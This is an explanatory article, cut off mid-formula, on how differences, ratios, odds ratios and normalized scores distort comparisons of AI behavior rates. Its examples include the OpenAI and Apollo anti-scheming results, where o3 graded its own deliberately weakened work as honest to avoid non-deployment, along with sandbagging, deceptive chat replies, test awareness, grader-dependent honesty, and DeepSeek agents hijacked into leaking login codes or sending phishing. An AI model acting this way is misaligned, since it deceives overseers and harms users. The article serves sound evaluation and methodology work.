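# How ratios, differences, odds ratios and normalized scores distort comparisons of AI model behavior

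## Four ways to compare how often models do something

To measure how often an AI model does something, such as refusing a harmless request or flattering its user, researchers run the model many times and divide the number of runs in which the behavior appears by the total. One rate alone rarely means much, so most published findings compare two, such as the rates for a new model and an older one, or for the same model before and after a change in its training. Researchers can subtract one rate from the other, divide one by the other, compare the odds, or rescale the rates between two reference points. All four calculations are legitimate and use the same counts, but they can make the same change look very different in size.

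Medicine and epidemiology dealt with this problem before AI research did. In 1995, headlines warned that contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. According to *Absolute versus relative risk* (Fischbach, 2026), the yearly risk was one in 7,000 for women who did not take the pill and two in 7,000 for women who did. Both "doubled" and "one more case a year for every 7,000 women" described the difference accurately. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews clinical trials, covers the choice between such measures. Its definitions apply to AI models almost unchanged.

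### From outputs to a rate

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an evaluation. A task gives the model a fixed input and sets a rule for what counts as success. A trial is one run of the model on that task, and developers carry out several because a model's outputs vary from run to run. A grader, or judge, then scores the result. It may be a person, a few lines of code or another AI model. Flattery is hard to detect with a fixed rule, so researchers often use a language model with written scoring instructions to grade it.

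*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were sycophantic, meaning too quick to praise, agree with or validate a user. The study used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The researchers sent the posts to the models through both the consumer websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked each reply 1 or 0 for each of three forms of sycophancy, one of which was validating the writer's behavior. The rate for each form is the share of valid replies marked 1. A fourth form needed no AI judge. The researchers gave each model the same conflict told from each side and counted the pair as sycophantic if the model cleared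 the narrator both times.

If a judge's count mixes two behaviors, no comparison of two rates can separate them. For example, a common test of sycophancy has a user object to the model's answer and records how often the model changes it. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this "flip rate" counts correcting a mistake and abandoning a right answer as the same event. They also replay each conversation without the objection and subtract the flips that happen anyway.

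Even a well-defined rate is uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of trials. Suppose that model A gives a sycophantic reply in 40 of 1,000 trials, a rate of 4%. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind might produce 33 such replies, or 46. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For outcomes scored 0 or 1, the standard error of a rate p measured over n trials is then

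SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For model A, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000), or about 0.62 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives a range of 2.8% to 5.2%. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. Four sycophantic replies in 100 trials would also give a rate of 4%, but the interval would be 0.2% to 7.8%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, because n is under a square root.

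The formula assumes independent trials. Klem and Peters submitted each prompt three times through the websites, and three answers to one prompt give less information than answers to three different prompts, so their analysis groups the replies by prompt. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the standard error tripled once questions about the same passage were grouped. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider set of similar questions. The simple formula suits claims about the wider set, but gives needlessly wide intervals for claims about the test alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that standard intervals leave out variation from the phrasing of the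 prompt, the model's temperature setting (which controls the randomness of its output) and the choice of judge.

Judges also make mistakes, and more trials will not remove them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers: its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it marks as cases, and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it marks as non-cases. Suppose a judge catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If model A's true rate is 4% and model B's is 2%, this judge will on average report 5.5% and 3.8%. Model A's rate then appears to be about one and a half times model B's, when it is actually twice as high. False alarms cause most of this distortion, because when a behavior is rare, most replies are non-cases that the judge could wrongly flag. The distortion can be worse if the judge's accuracy differs between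 the two models. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), even a modest remaining bias can produce a false claim about which model scores higher when the two are nearly tied. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluation bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking AI judges against human judgments on a representative sample.

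### The four statistics

In this example, model A is sycophantic in 40 of 1,000 trials and model B in 20 of 1,000, so their rates are p<sub>A</sub> = 0.04 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.02. We ignore errors by the judge and compare model A's rate against model B's, which we call the baseline rate.

The difference is p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>, here 2 percentage points. It directly gives the number of extra events, in this case 20 more sycophantic replies in every 1,000. Its standard error combines those of the two rates as √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²), or 0.76 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question, which usually gives a narrower interval.

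The ratio is p<sub>A</sub>/p<sub>B</sub>, here 2. Medical papers call it the risk ratio or relative risk. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1/p<sub>B</sub>, where p<sub>B</sub> is the baseline. The maximum is 50 for a baseline of 2% and 1.25 for a baseline of 80%. The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. It is unstable when the baseline is close to zero, because the standard error for a rare behavior is small in percentage points but large relative to the behavior's rate. For model A, the standard error is 15% of the rate, compared with about 1% for a rate of 90% over the same number of trials. The interval around a ratio therefore needs its own calculation, which matters for claims like the thirtyfold fall in covert actions reported by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

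The odds ratio starts from odds rather than rates. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Model A's odds are 40 to 960, or 0.0417, and model B's are 20 to 980, or 0.0204. The odds ratio is

[p<sub>A</sub>/(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)] / [p<sub>B</sub>/(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)],

which comes to 2.04. Few people outside betting think in odds, and the statistic owes much of its popularity to logistic regression, the standard method for modeling yes-or-no outcomes. That method works on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the odds, where equal steps are equal odds ratios. A researcher who fits such a model gets odds ratios from it almost automatically.

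A normalized score places a rate between two reference points, a floor that becomes 0 and a ceiling that becomes 1:

(p − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

With model B's rate as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, model A scores (4 − 2)/(100 − 2), or 0.02. But a researcher could instead use the rate of a model instructed to flatter as the ceiling. If that rate were 5%, model A would score (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.67, even though neither model's behavior had changed. If it were 2.1%, the score would be 20, and if it were 1%, the score would be −2. When the floor and ceiling are close together, the denominator is small, and sampling error alone can inflate the score or reverse its sign.

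Now suppose the behavior is common, with model A showing it in 90% of trials and model B in 80%. The odds are 9 for A and 4 for B.

| Statistic | 4% against 2% | 90% against 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.125 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| Normalized score of model A (floor: model B's rate; ceiling: 100%) | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The gap between 90% and 80% is five times as large as the gap between 4% and 2% when measured by subtraction, much smaller when measured by division, and similar in size when measured by odds. Published results can also change order between scales, as the UK AI Security Institute's odds ratios for unsanctioned behavior do. No scale is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to know how many more users will receive a flattering answer needs the difference, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether a change in training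 removed most of a rare fault. Either figure is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. Higgins and colleagues observe that a ratio of 0.75 could describe a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%, and that a difference of 2 points could be a move from 58% to 60% or from 1% to 3%.

### When an odds ratio can stand in for a ratio

In the table the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio for 4% against 2%, and is twice the ratio for 90% against 80%. An identity that Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, use in a medical setting accounts for both results. Rearranged slightly, it reads

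odds ratio = ratio × (1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>A</sub>).

The last factor compares how often the two models do not show the behavior. When the behavior is rare in both, these rates are both near 100%, so the factor is close to 1. For 4% against 2%, it is 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. For 90% against 80%, it is 0.20/0.10, or 2, which turns a ratio of 1.125 into an odds ratio of 2.25. The odds ratio therefore approximates the ratio only when the behavior is rare. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, put the threshold at about 10%, above which the odds ratio can substantially overstate the ratio. Higgins and colleagues mention 20%. The gap between the two statistics widens gradually, so neither figure is a sharp boundary.

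Many of the behaviors that AI researchers measure are well above either threshold. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), which tested 17 models, reports sycophancy rates of 40% for the Mistral family and 12% for the GPT family, a ratio of 3.3 and an odds ratio of 4.9. The largest odds ratio that Klem and Peters give in their abstract for websites against APIs is 7.56, with a 95% interval from 6.22 to 9.20. An odds ratio of 7.56 could describe a rise from 5% to 28%, where the ratio is 5.7, or a rise from 50% to 88%, where the ratio is 1.8. Their analysis also reports differences in percentage points, which narrows the possibilities considerably. The abstract gives the rates for one result. On the test with two sides of a conflict, DeepSeek was sycophantic in 43% of cases through its website and 82.3% through its API, a difference of 39.3 points, a ratio of 1.9 and an odds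 ratio of about 6.2. This odds ratio does not mean "6.2 times as often", since the ratio cannot exceed 2.3 when the baseline is 43%.

The odds ratio has one practical advantage over the ratio, because it expresses the same comparison whether researchers count a behavior or its absence. In the 90% against 80% comparison, counting the replies that are not sycophantic gives rates of 10% and 20%. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, going from 2.25 to 1/2.25, and the difference changes only its sign, but the ratio goes from 1.125 to 0.5. The same finding can therefore be reported as "model A flatters 1.125 times as often" or, if every reply that does not flatter counts as honest, as "model A gives half as many honest answers". Researchers who report a ratio have chosen which outcome to count, and for a behavior like refusal, whose opposite is compliance, either choice can seem natural.

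### Percent, percentage points and "times more"

A rise from 2% to 4% is a rise of 2 percentage points, or 100 percent. Percentage points measure the difference between the two rates. A percent change measures that difference as a share of the baseline rate, and equals (ratio − 1) × 100. Papers often write both with a percent sign, which can cause confusion. In an invented example, Miller lists scores of 65.5% and 63.0% with a difference of "+2.5%". Readers are unlikely to be misled when both scores are shown, but "2.5% better" quoted alone could also describe a rise from 63.0% to about 64.6%.

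Comparing a rate of 90% with one of 80% gives an odds ratio of 2.25, which means the odds are 125% higher. The rate itself is 12.5% higher, or 10 percentage points. A headline that reports the 125% without the word "odds" overstates the relative increase in the rate tenfold.

"Three times as likely" means a ratio of 3, but "three times more likely" is ambiguous. Many writers use it to mean a ratio of 3, as do Higgins and colleagues, who also describe that ratio as a 200% increase. Read literally, it means adding three times the baseline to the baseline, which gives a ratio of 4. With a baseline of 2%, the first reading gives 6% and the second gives 8%, so readers need the actual rates to know which one the writer meant.

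## OpenAI and Apollo's thirtyfold fall in covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research announced that a new form of safety training had cut covert actions, a kind of deceptive behavior, about thirtyfold in two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives both the ratio and the underlying rates, which fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. The ratio follows from these rates, but it is much less certain than it looks because the rate in the denominator is below 0.5%.

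### The training and the tests

The researchers were ultimately concerned about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, said that the models of 2025 did not follow coherent long-term plans of this kind. The study therefore measured something simpler, covert actions, which OpenAI defines as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a test in which o3 had to grade a transcript of its own earlier work, where it had underperformed on purpose. The prompt warned that the developers would not deploy the model if this were discovered. In rare cases, o3 deliberately graded the transcript as honest work.

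OpenAI took the versions of o3 and o4-mini that its customers already used and trained them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The first rule was "No covert actions or strategic deception, directly or indirectly." The models worked through training tasks with the rules in the prompt, and the researchers kept the transcripts in which a model acted honestly and cited the rules in its reasoning. They then trained the models to reproduce those transcripts without the rules in the prompt. Afterward, they used reinforcement learning to reward the models based only on their actions, not their reasoning.

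Each training task combined a job with a rule that made the job impossible to finish honestly, and the right response was to stop and report the conflict. A model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in near-identical tasks that it could complete within the rules. The tests were much broader than the training tasks. Different researchers built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, or simulated situations, covering behaviors such as sabotage, cheating on coding tests and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

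Each environment had a yes-or-no criterion for covert actions, based only on what the model did. People then read the model's written reasoning for every run that met the criterion, and counted the run only if the model plainly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn says this took about six people several days, and that a looser count might have roughly doubled every rate. In that case, o3's rates would have been about 26% and 0.8%. The difference would have doubled from 12.6 to 25.2 points, but the ratio would still have been 32.5. An error that multiplies both rates by the same factor does not change their ratio, but false alarms add to both rates, which does distort it.

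### The result on each scale

| Statistic | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before and after training | 13.0%, 0.4% | 8.7%, 0.3% |
| Difference | −12.6 points | −8.4 points |
| Ratio, before to after | 32.5 | 29 |
| Odds ratio, before to after | 37.2 | 31.7 |
| Ratio of clean runs, after to before | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The share of o3's runs without a covert action rose from 87% to 99.6%, so the same training that cut covert actions thirtyfold made runs without them 1.14 times as common. Even if training had eliminated covert actions entirely, the second ratio would have reached only 100/87, or 1.15.

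In percentage points, o3's improvement was one and a half times o4-mini's, but their ratios are so close that rounding makes it impossible to say which is larger. For o3, a published rate of 13.0% could be anything between 12.95% and 13.05%, and 0.4% anything between 0.35% and 0.45%, so the ratio could be as low as 12.95/0.45, or about 29, and as high as 13.05/0.35, or about 37. For o4-mini the range is 25 to 35. Rounding has much less effect on the difference, which for o3 must lie between 12.5 and 12.7 points.

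Nearly all the uncertainty in o3's ratio comes from the smaller rate, the one after training. Reporting that rate to one more decimal place would remove most of the uncertainty. If it were 0.40%, for example, the ratio would be between 32 and 33.

### An interval around the ratio

Publishing the counts removes rounding error but not sampling error. The standard error of a rate p over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing it by p gives the relative error, whose square is (1 − p)/(np), or 1/a − 1/n, where a = np is the number of events. The relative error therefore depends mostly on the number of events. A rate based on four events has a standard error of about half the rate, whether those events came from 1,000 trials or 100,000.

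When one rate is divided by another, the squared relative errors add up. Statisticians do this calculation on the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, so its sampling error is lopsided. The logarithm makes the error roughly symmetrical. Its standard error is approximately

SE(log ratio) = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂),

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two conditions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials. To get a 95% interval, researchers add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm of the ratio and then convert the two ends back.

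The two announcements give rates but not the number of trials, so the following counts are invented to show the method. Suppose a model took covert actions in 130 of 1,000 trials before training and in 4 of 1,000 after it. The ratio is 32.5, the same as for o3. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/130 − 1/1,000 + 1/4 − 1/1,000), or 0.51, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 12 to 88. The same counts give a difference of 12.6 points, with an interval from 10.5 to 14.7. These counts would therefore let a reader estimate the difference to within about a sixth of its size, but conclude little about the ratio except that training cut the behavior at least twelvefold.

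In this example, 97% of the squared standard error of the log ratio comes from the four events after training. Testing the untrained model ten times as often would barely change the interval, which would still run from about 12 to 87. Testing the trained model ten times as often, and finding 40 events in 10,000 trials, would narrow it to between 23 and 46. Researchers who plan to report a ratio should therefore run most of their trials in the condition where the behavior is rare. Almost all of the error in the difference, however, comes from the 130 events before training.

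A single run can also change the ratio a lot. If the trained model had taken three covert actions instead of four, the ratio would be 43, and with five it would be 26, while the difference would change by only 0.1 percentage points either way. Chance alone can change the count by more than one. If the trained model's true rate were 0.4%, about four in five repeats of a 1,000-trial test would find between two and six covert actions, giving ratios from 22 to 65.

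The real intervals would probably be wider still, because OpenAI and Apollo's rates summarize 26 different evaluations, and runs in the same environment tend to have similar results. If most of the remaining covert actions came from one or two environments, the choice of environments would matter as much as the number of runs.

Writing the same result as a percentage reduction hides much of this instability. Going from 130 events to 4 is a fall of 97%. With three events the fall would be 98%, and with five it would be 96%. The ratio's interval of 12 to 88 becomes 92% to 99%. A reduction cannot exceed 100%, so large changes in the ratio become small changes near that limit. Both forms are correct, but "thirtyfold" suggests that the result can be distinguished from a twentyfold or fortyfold fall, and four events are too few to support that.

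### When the count reaches zero

If the trained model had taken no covert actions, the ratio would be 130 divided by zero, which is undefined. The ordinary standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), would be zero because p is zero, as if the researchers had proved that the behavior never happens.

A better calculation finds the largest true rate that could plausibly have produced no events. If the rate is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. With no events in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.3%. Treating the untrained model's 13% as exact, the researchers could say that training cut the rate at least 43-fold. With no events in 100 trials, the upper bound is about 3%, and they could claim only a fourfold fall.

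Researchers who need a single number often add 0.5 to each count, including the counts of runs without a covert action. A result of 130 against 0 then becomes 130.5 against 0.5, a ratio of 261, with an interval from about 16 to 4,200. The 261 means very little because it depends on the number of trials. If the researchers ran twice as many trials and got the same rates, 13% and zero, the ratio would roughly double to 521. The correction is useful for including a zero result in a larger statistical analysis, but "261 times less often" would be a bad headline.

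One of the study's sandbagging tests, which gives a model a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, produced a zero of this kind. After the anti-scheming training, o4-mini sandbagged in none of 600 trials. After a large amount of further training in skills such as coding, it sandbagged in 14 of 600, a difference of 2.3 points. The half-event correction gives a ratio of 29, almost the same as o4-mini's headline improvement, but the interval around it runs from about 2 to nearly 500. The rule of three puts the rate before the extra training at no more than 0.5%, so sandbagging clearly became more common, but the counts barely constrain the factor by which it rose.

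### Why a ratio is still useful near zero

Across all the evaluations, this further training raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research calls this a "slight degradation" and notes that the new rate is still far below the original 8.7%. "Slight" is a fair description of a rise of half a percentage point. But the thirtyfold headline is a ratio, and by that measure covert actions became 2.7 times as common (between 2.1 and 3.4 times, allowing for rounding), while the overall improvement shrank from 29-fold to 11-fold. Hobbhahn adds that the model's reasoning now cited the anti-scheming rules in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%.

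The ratio shows gains in reliability that the difference makes easy to miss. Once a rate is down to 0.4%, no further improvement can exceed 0.4 points. Suppose a better technique cut o3's rate again, to 0.04%. The difference would be only 0.36 points, and the share of clean runs would rise from 99.6% to 99.96%. But a covert action occurs about once in every 8 runs at 13%, once in 250 at 0.4%, and once in 2,500 at 0.04%. If developers want an AI agent to work through long series of tasks unattended, each tenfold fall lets it do about ten times as many before they can expect the first covert action. They have good reason to think in ratios, provided they run enough trials to measure those ratios.

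### A smaller ratio and a larger difference

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations closer to everyday use of ChatGPT. Its internal Chat Deception evaluation includes cases where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. The deception rate on this evaluation fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The table compares this change with the others that OpenAI and Apollo reported, dividing the larger rate by the smaller in each case.

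| Measure | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | −12.6 points | 32.5 |
| Deception in the chat test | 31.4% | 14.2% | −17.2 points | 2.2 |
| Stated awareness of a test, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | +2.2 points | 2.0 |
| Stated awareness of a test, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% | +4.6 points | 6.1 |
| Stated awareness of a test, capabilities training only | 2.0% | 20.6% | +18.6 points | 10.3 |

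OpenAI writes that it does not fully understand why "a larger reduction was not observed" in the chat test. The reduction there was smaller than in the scheming tests when measured as a ratio, but larger in percentage points. The training prevented about 17 deceptive replies in every 100 chat tests and fewer than 13 covert actions in every 100 runs of the scheming tests.

Disappointment is still reasonable, because one reply in seven remained deceptive, and a method that had taught models not to deceive should have left few failures in either setting. OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable because the chat test uses a different methodology. Hobbhahn says the chat test's examples come from real cases in which a model had been deceptive, so 31.4% is not the share of ordinary ChatGPT conversations that contain deception.

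One possible explanation for the gap is that the trained models had partly learned to recognize tests. The last three rows of the table show how often a model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated. Hobbhahn describes o3's rise as a "100% increase", which is accurate but sounds more alarming than 2.2 points. The rise for o4-mini was about twice as large in points and three times as large by ratio. The largest rise on either scale came from a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

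The difference is more useful than the ratio for judging whether this awareness could account for the fall in covert actions. If the averages cover the same runs, the trained o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of them. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, awareness would explain only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, so awareness could in principle account for most of the fall. These limits can't be calculated from the ratios alone, which show only that awareness doubled while covert actions fell thirtyfold.

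The limit covers only awareness that the models put into words, and Apollo's strict definition excluded remarks that the situation might be a simulation. The researchers also tested the effect of awareness by editing o3's reasoning. In Hobbhahn's account, covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when they removed signs of awareness, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted them. Awareness therefore affects the results, though Hobbhahn thinks it very unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

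### Baselines, averages and later results

A large ratio can also come from a change in the definition of the behavior. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that when Apollo Research tightened its criterion for deception in one environment, an impossible programming task, GPT-5's measured rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%. That is a 27-fold fall with no change to the model. The same page reports an average rate of 5.12% for o3 over 24 environments, less than half the 13% in the anti-scheming study. From that lower baseline, training would have to bring o3's rate down to 0.16% to match the study's ratio. The thirtyfold figure therefore describes the method's effect on one set of tests under one scoring method.

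Averages can also hide opposite changes. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared the public release of o3 with an earlier version from late in its capabilities training. This comparison was separate from the anti-scheming experiment but used some of the same environments. In one that tests whether a model will falsify measurement logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, a 136-fold improvement. In the sandbagging test described above, they rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, more than sixfold. The average of the two environments fell from 48% to 6%, which hides the increase in the second. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) ran part of the same suite on models trained on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. It found no significant difference on average, although the models' ranking changed from test to test.

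In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues assessed the anti-scheming method more skeptically in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, writing that the training "generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders". In their own experiments, on versions of o3 without safety training, they gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores it. A late version broke an explicit promise to be honest in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The difference between the two rates thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and their ratio from 1.7 to 9.7. If a model's honesty depends this heavily on what it expects a grader to reward, a very low rate of covert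 actions in tests may not carry over to settings where it expects no grader.

Covert actions have also become rare in newer models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its publications and evaluations, reports that GPT-5.4 (March 2026) has low rates of covert deception, comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, but gives no figures. Two models with low rates could still differ severalfold, and readers would need the number of events and trials to tell whether they did.

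## The US government's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, makes three claims about how the models behave.

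In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. Agents based on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average "12 times more likely" than US frontier models to follow such instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US reference models responded to 8%. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

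Only the jailbreak claim comes with its rates, so readers can't convert the others to different scales. The difference is 86 percentage points, the ratio is 11.75 and the odds ratio is 180. The ratio is close to 12.5, the maximum possible with a baseline of 8%.

The hijacking ratio is almost the same, but the underlying rates could be very different. A ratio of 12 is possible with any US rate up to 8.3%. If US agents followed malicious instructions in 8% of tests, DeepSeek's followed them in 96%. If the US rate was 0.1%, DeepSeek's was 1.2%. A company deciding whether to let a DeepSeek agent read its email would want to know the actual rate.

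### The rates behind the two ratios

Press accounts of the full evaluation give some hijacking rates for single tasks, but not the average. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. The difference is 33 points and the ratio is about 9, or between 8 and 11 allowing for rounding. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none, so the difference is 48 points and the ratio is undefined. Neither result is for R1-0528, the model in the headline claim. But they show that DeepSeek's rates on at least some tasks were in the tens of percent, which makes both the "96% against 8%" and "1.2% against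 0.1%" readings of the headline look unlikely.

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and measured the share of CCP talking points that their answers reflected. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives rates between 1.4% and 3.6% for the US models, as well as rates for R1 and R1-0528. Ticong gives the rates for V3.1.

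| DeepSeek model | Language | Rate | Ratio to lowest US rate | Ratio to highest US rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 0.9% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| R1 | Chinese | 9.3% | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| V3.1 | English | 5% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| V3.1 | Chinese | 12% | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| R1-0528 | English | 15.9% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| R1-0528 | Chinese | 25.7% | 18.4 | 7.1 |

The mean of the six DeepSeek rates is 11.5%, four times a US rate of 2.9%. NIST's "four times" figure is therefore probably an average over models and languages, although the announcement doesn't explain the calculation. If so, it combines comparisons whose ratios range from a quarter to 18. In English, the original R1 repeated fewer CCP talking points than any of the US models, while R1-0528, released four months later, repeated at least four times as many.

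The results for the two R1 models also show how the choice of scale affects a comparison of trends. *Red Lines* describes the rise from R1 to R1-0528 in English as "comparable" to the rise in Chinese. The rises were similar in percentage points, at 15.0 in English and 16.4 in Chinese. But the English rate rose nearly 18-fold because it started below 1%, while the Chinese rate rose 2.8-fold.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) further changed the comparison by reporting four times as many inaccurate and misleading "responses". CAISI scored talking points, and one response can contain several. If DeepSeek's models averaged more talking points per misleading response than the US models did, the ratio for responses would be below four.

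### How the 12 was repeated

NIST's original sentence named the model version and included "on average". Axios kept "on average" and "most secure model" but had no rates to report. By June 2026, the executive summary of *Red Lines* had shortened the claim to say only that agents built on DeepSeek's models "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The Washington Times (2026) quoted that sentence the same month, also without rates.

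The shorter version is in the present tense and applies to DeepSeek agents in general, but the measurement was nine months old and covered one model. CAISI had since evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, but published no hijacking results for it. A ratio also goes out of date faster than a rate, because it depends on two sets of models. If the original rates were 24% and 2%, and new US models brought the reference rate down to 1%, the ratio would double from 12 to 24 with no change in DeepSeek's agents.

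*Red Lines* uses the figure to argue for judging Chinese systems "in absolute terms", by what they can do and not by how far they trail American ones. Judging DeepSeek that way requires its own rate, which a ratio alone doesn't provide. Elsewhere the report cites a different test of prompt injection (planting instructions in an AI system's input), in which 77% of attacks succeeded against R1 and 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview. In this test, DeepSeek's model was 2.9 times as vulnerable. This ratio is much smaller than 12, but the two rates are more informative, because they also show that the American model failed in more than a quarter of the attacks.

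### Which models to compare with

NIST's announcement compares R1-0528 with "evaluated U.S. frontier models" for hijacking and with "U.S. reference models" for jailbreaks and narratives. It doesn't specify whether these are the same group or how CAISI combined results across models. The choice of models and the method of combining their results can each change a ratio severalfold.

Suppose a DeepSeek agent follows malicious instructions in 36% of tests, and three reference models do so in 1%, 3% and 8%. The reference models' mean rate is 4%, and 36% is 9 times that. Dividing 36% by each reference model's rate instead gives ratios of 36, 12 and 4.5. Their mean is 17.5, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 12.5. A writer could report 9, 12.5 or 17.5 as "on average, many times more likely", or could get the largest or smallest ratio, 36 or 4.5, by choosing a single reference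 model.

The mean of the ratios is the hardest to defend. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) discussed tests of computer speed in which engineers divided each machine's results by those of a reference machine and then averaged the ratios. They showed that the ranking of the machines could depend on which one was the reference. The same can happen with AI models. Suppose attacks on model X succeed 10% of the time on one task and 1% on another, while attacks on model Y succeed 1% and 10% of the time. The ratios of X to Y are 10 and 0.1, with a mean of 5.05. The ratios of Y to X are 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so each model appears about five times as vulnerable as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which is why Fleming and Wallace recommended it for averaging ratios.

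Very low reference rates can also inflate the geometric mean of the ratios. Adding a fourth reference model with a rate of 0.1% to the earlier example would raise the geometric mean from 12.5 to 29 and the mean of the ratios from 17.5 to 103. Dividing by the mean reference rate would give 12, up from 9. If the fourth model's rate were zero, neither average of the ratios would be defined, but dividing by the mean rate would still give 12. Since one US model reportedly had a rate of zero on the phishing task, CAISI probably averaged the US models' rates before dividing.

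The right average depends on the question. A company that uses a mix of the reference models and wants to know how many more hijackings to expect after switching to DeepSeek should average the rates first. The geometric mean better describes a typical proportional gap. The difference is the same whether the averaging comes before or after the subtraction, since 36% minus the mean rate of 4% is 32 points, and the three separate differences also average 32 points.

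CAISI compared the most secure of three DeepSeek models with a group of US models. This choice favored DeepSeek, because using the average DeepSeek model would presumably have given a larger ratio.

### One attempt or many

A hijacking test usually gives the attacker one attempt, but real attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

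1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

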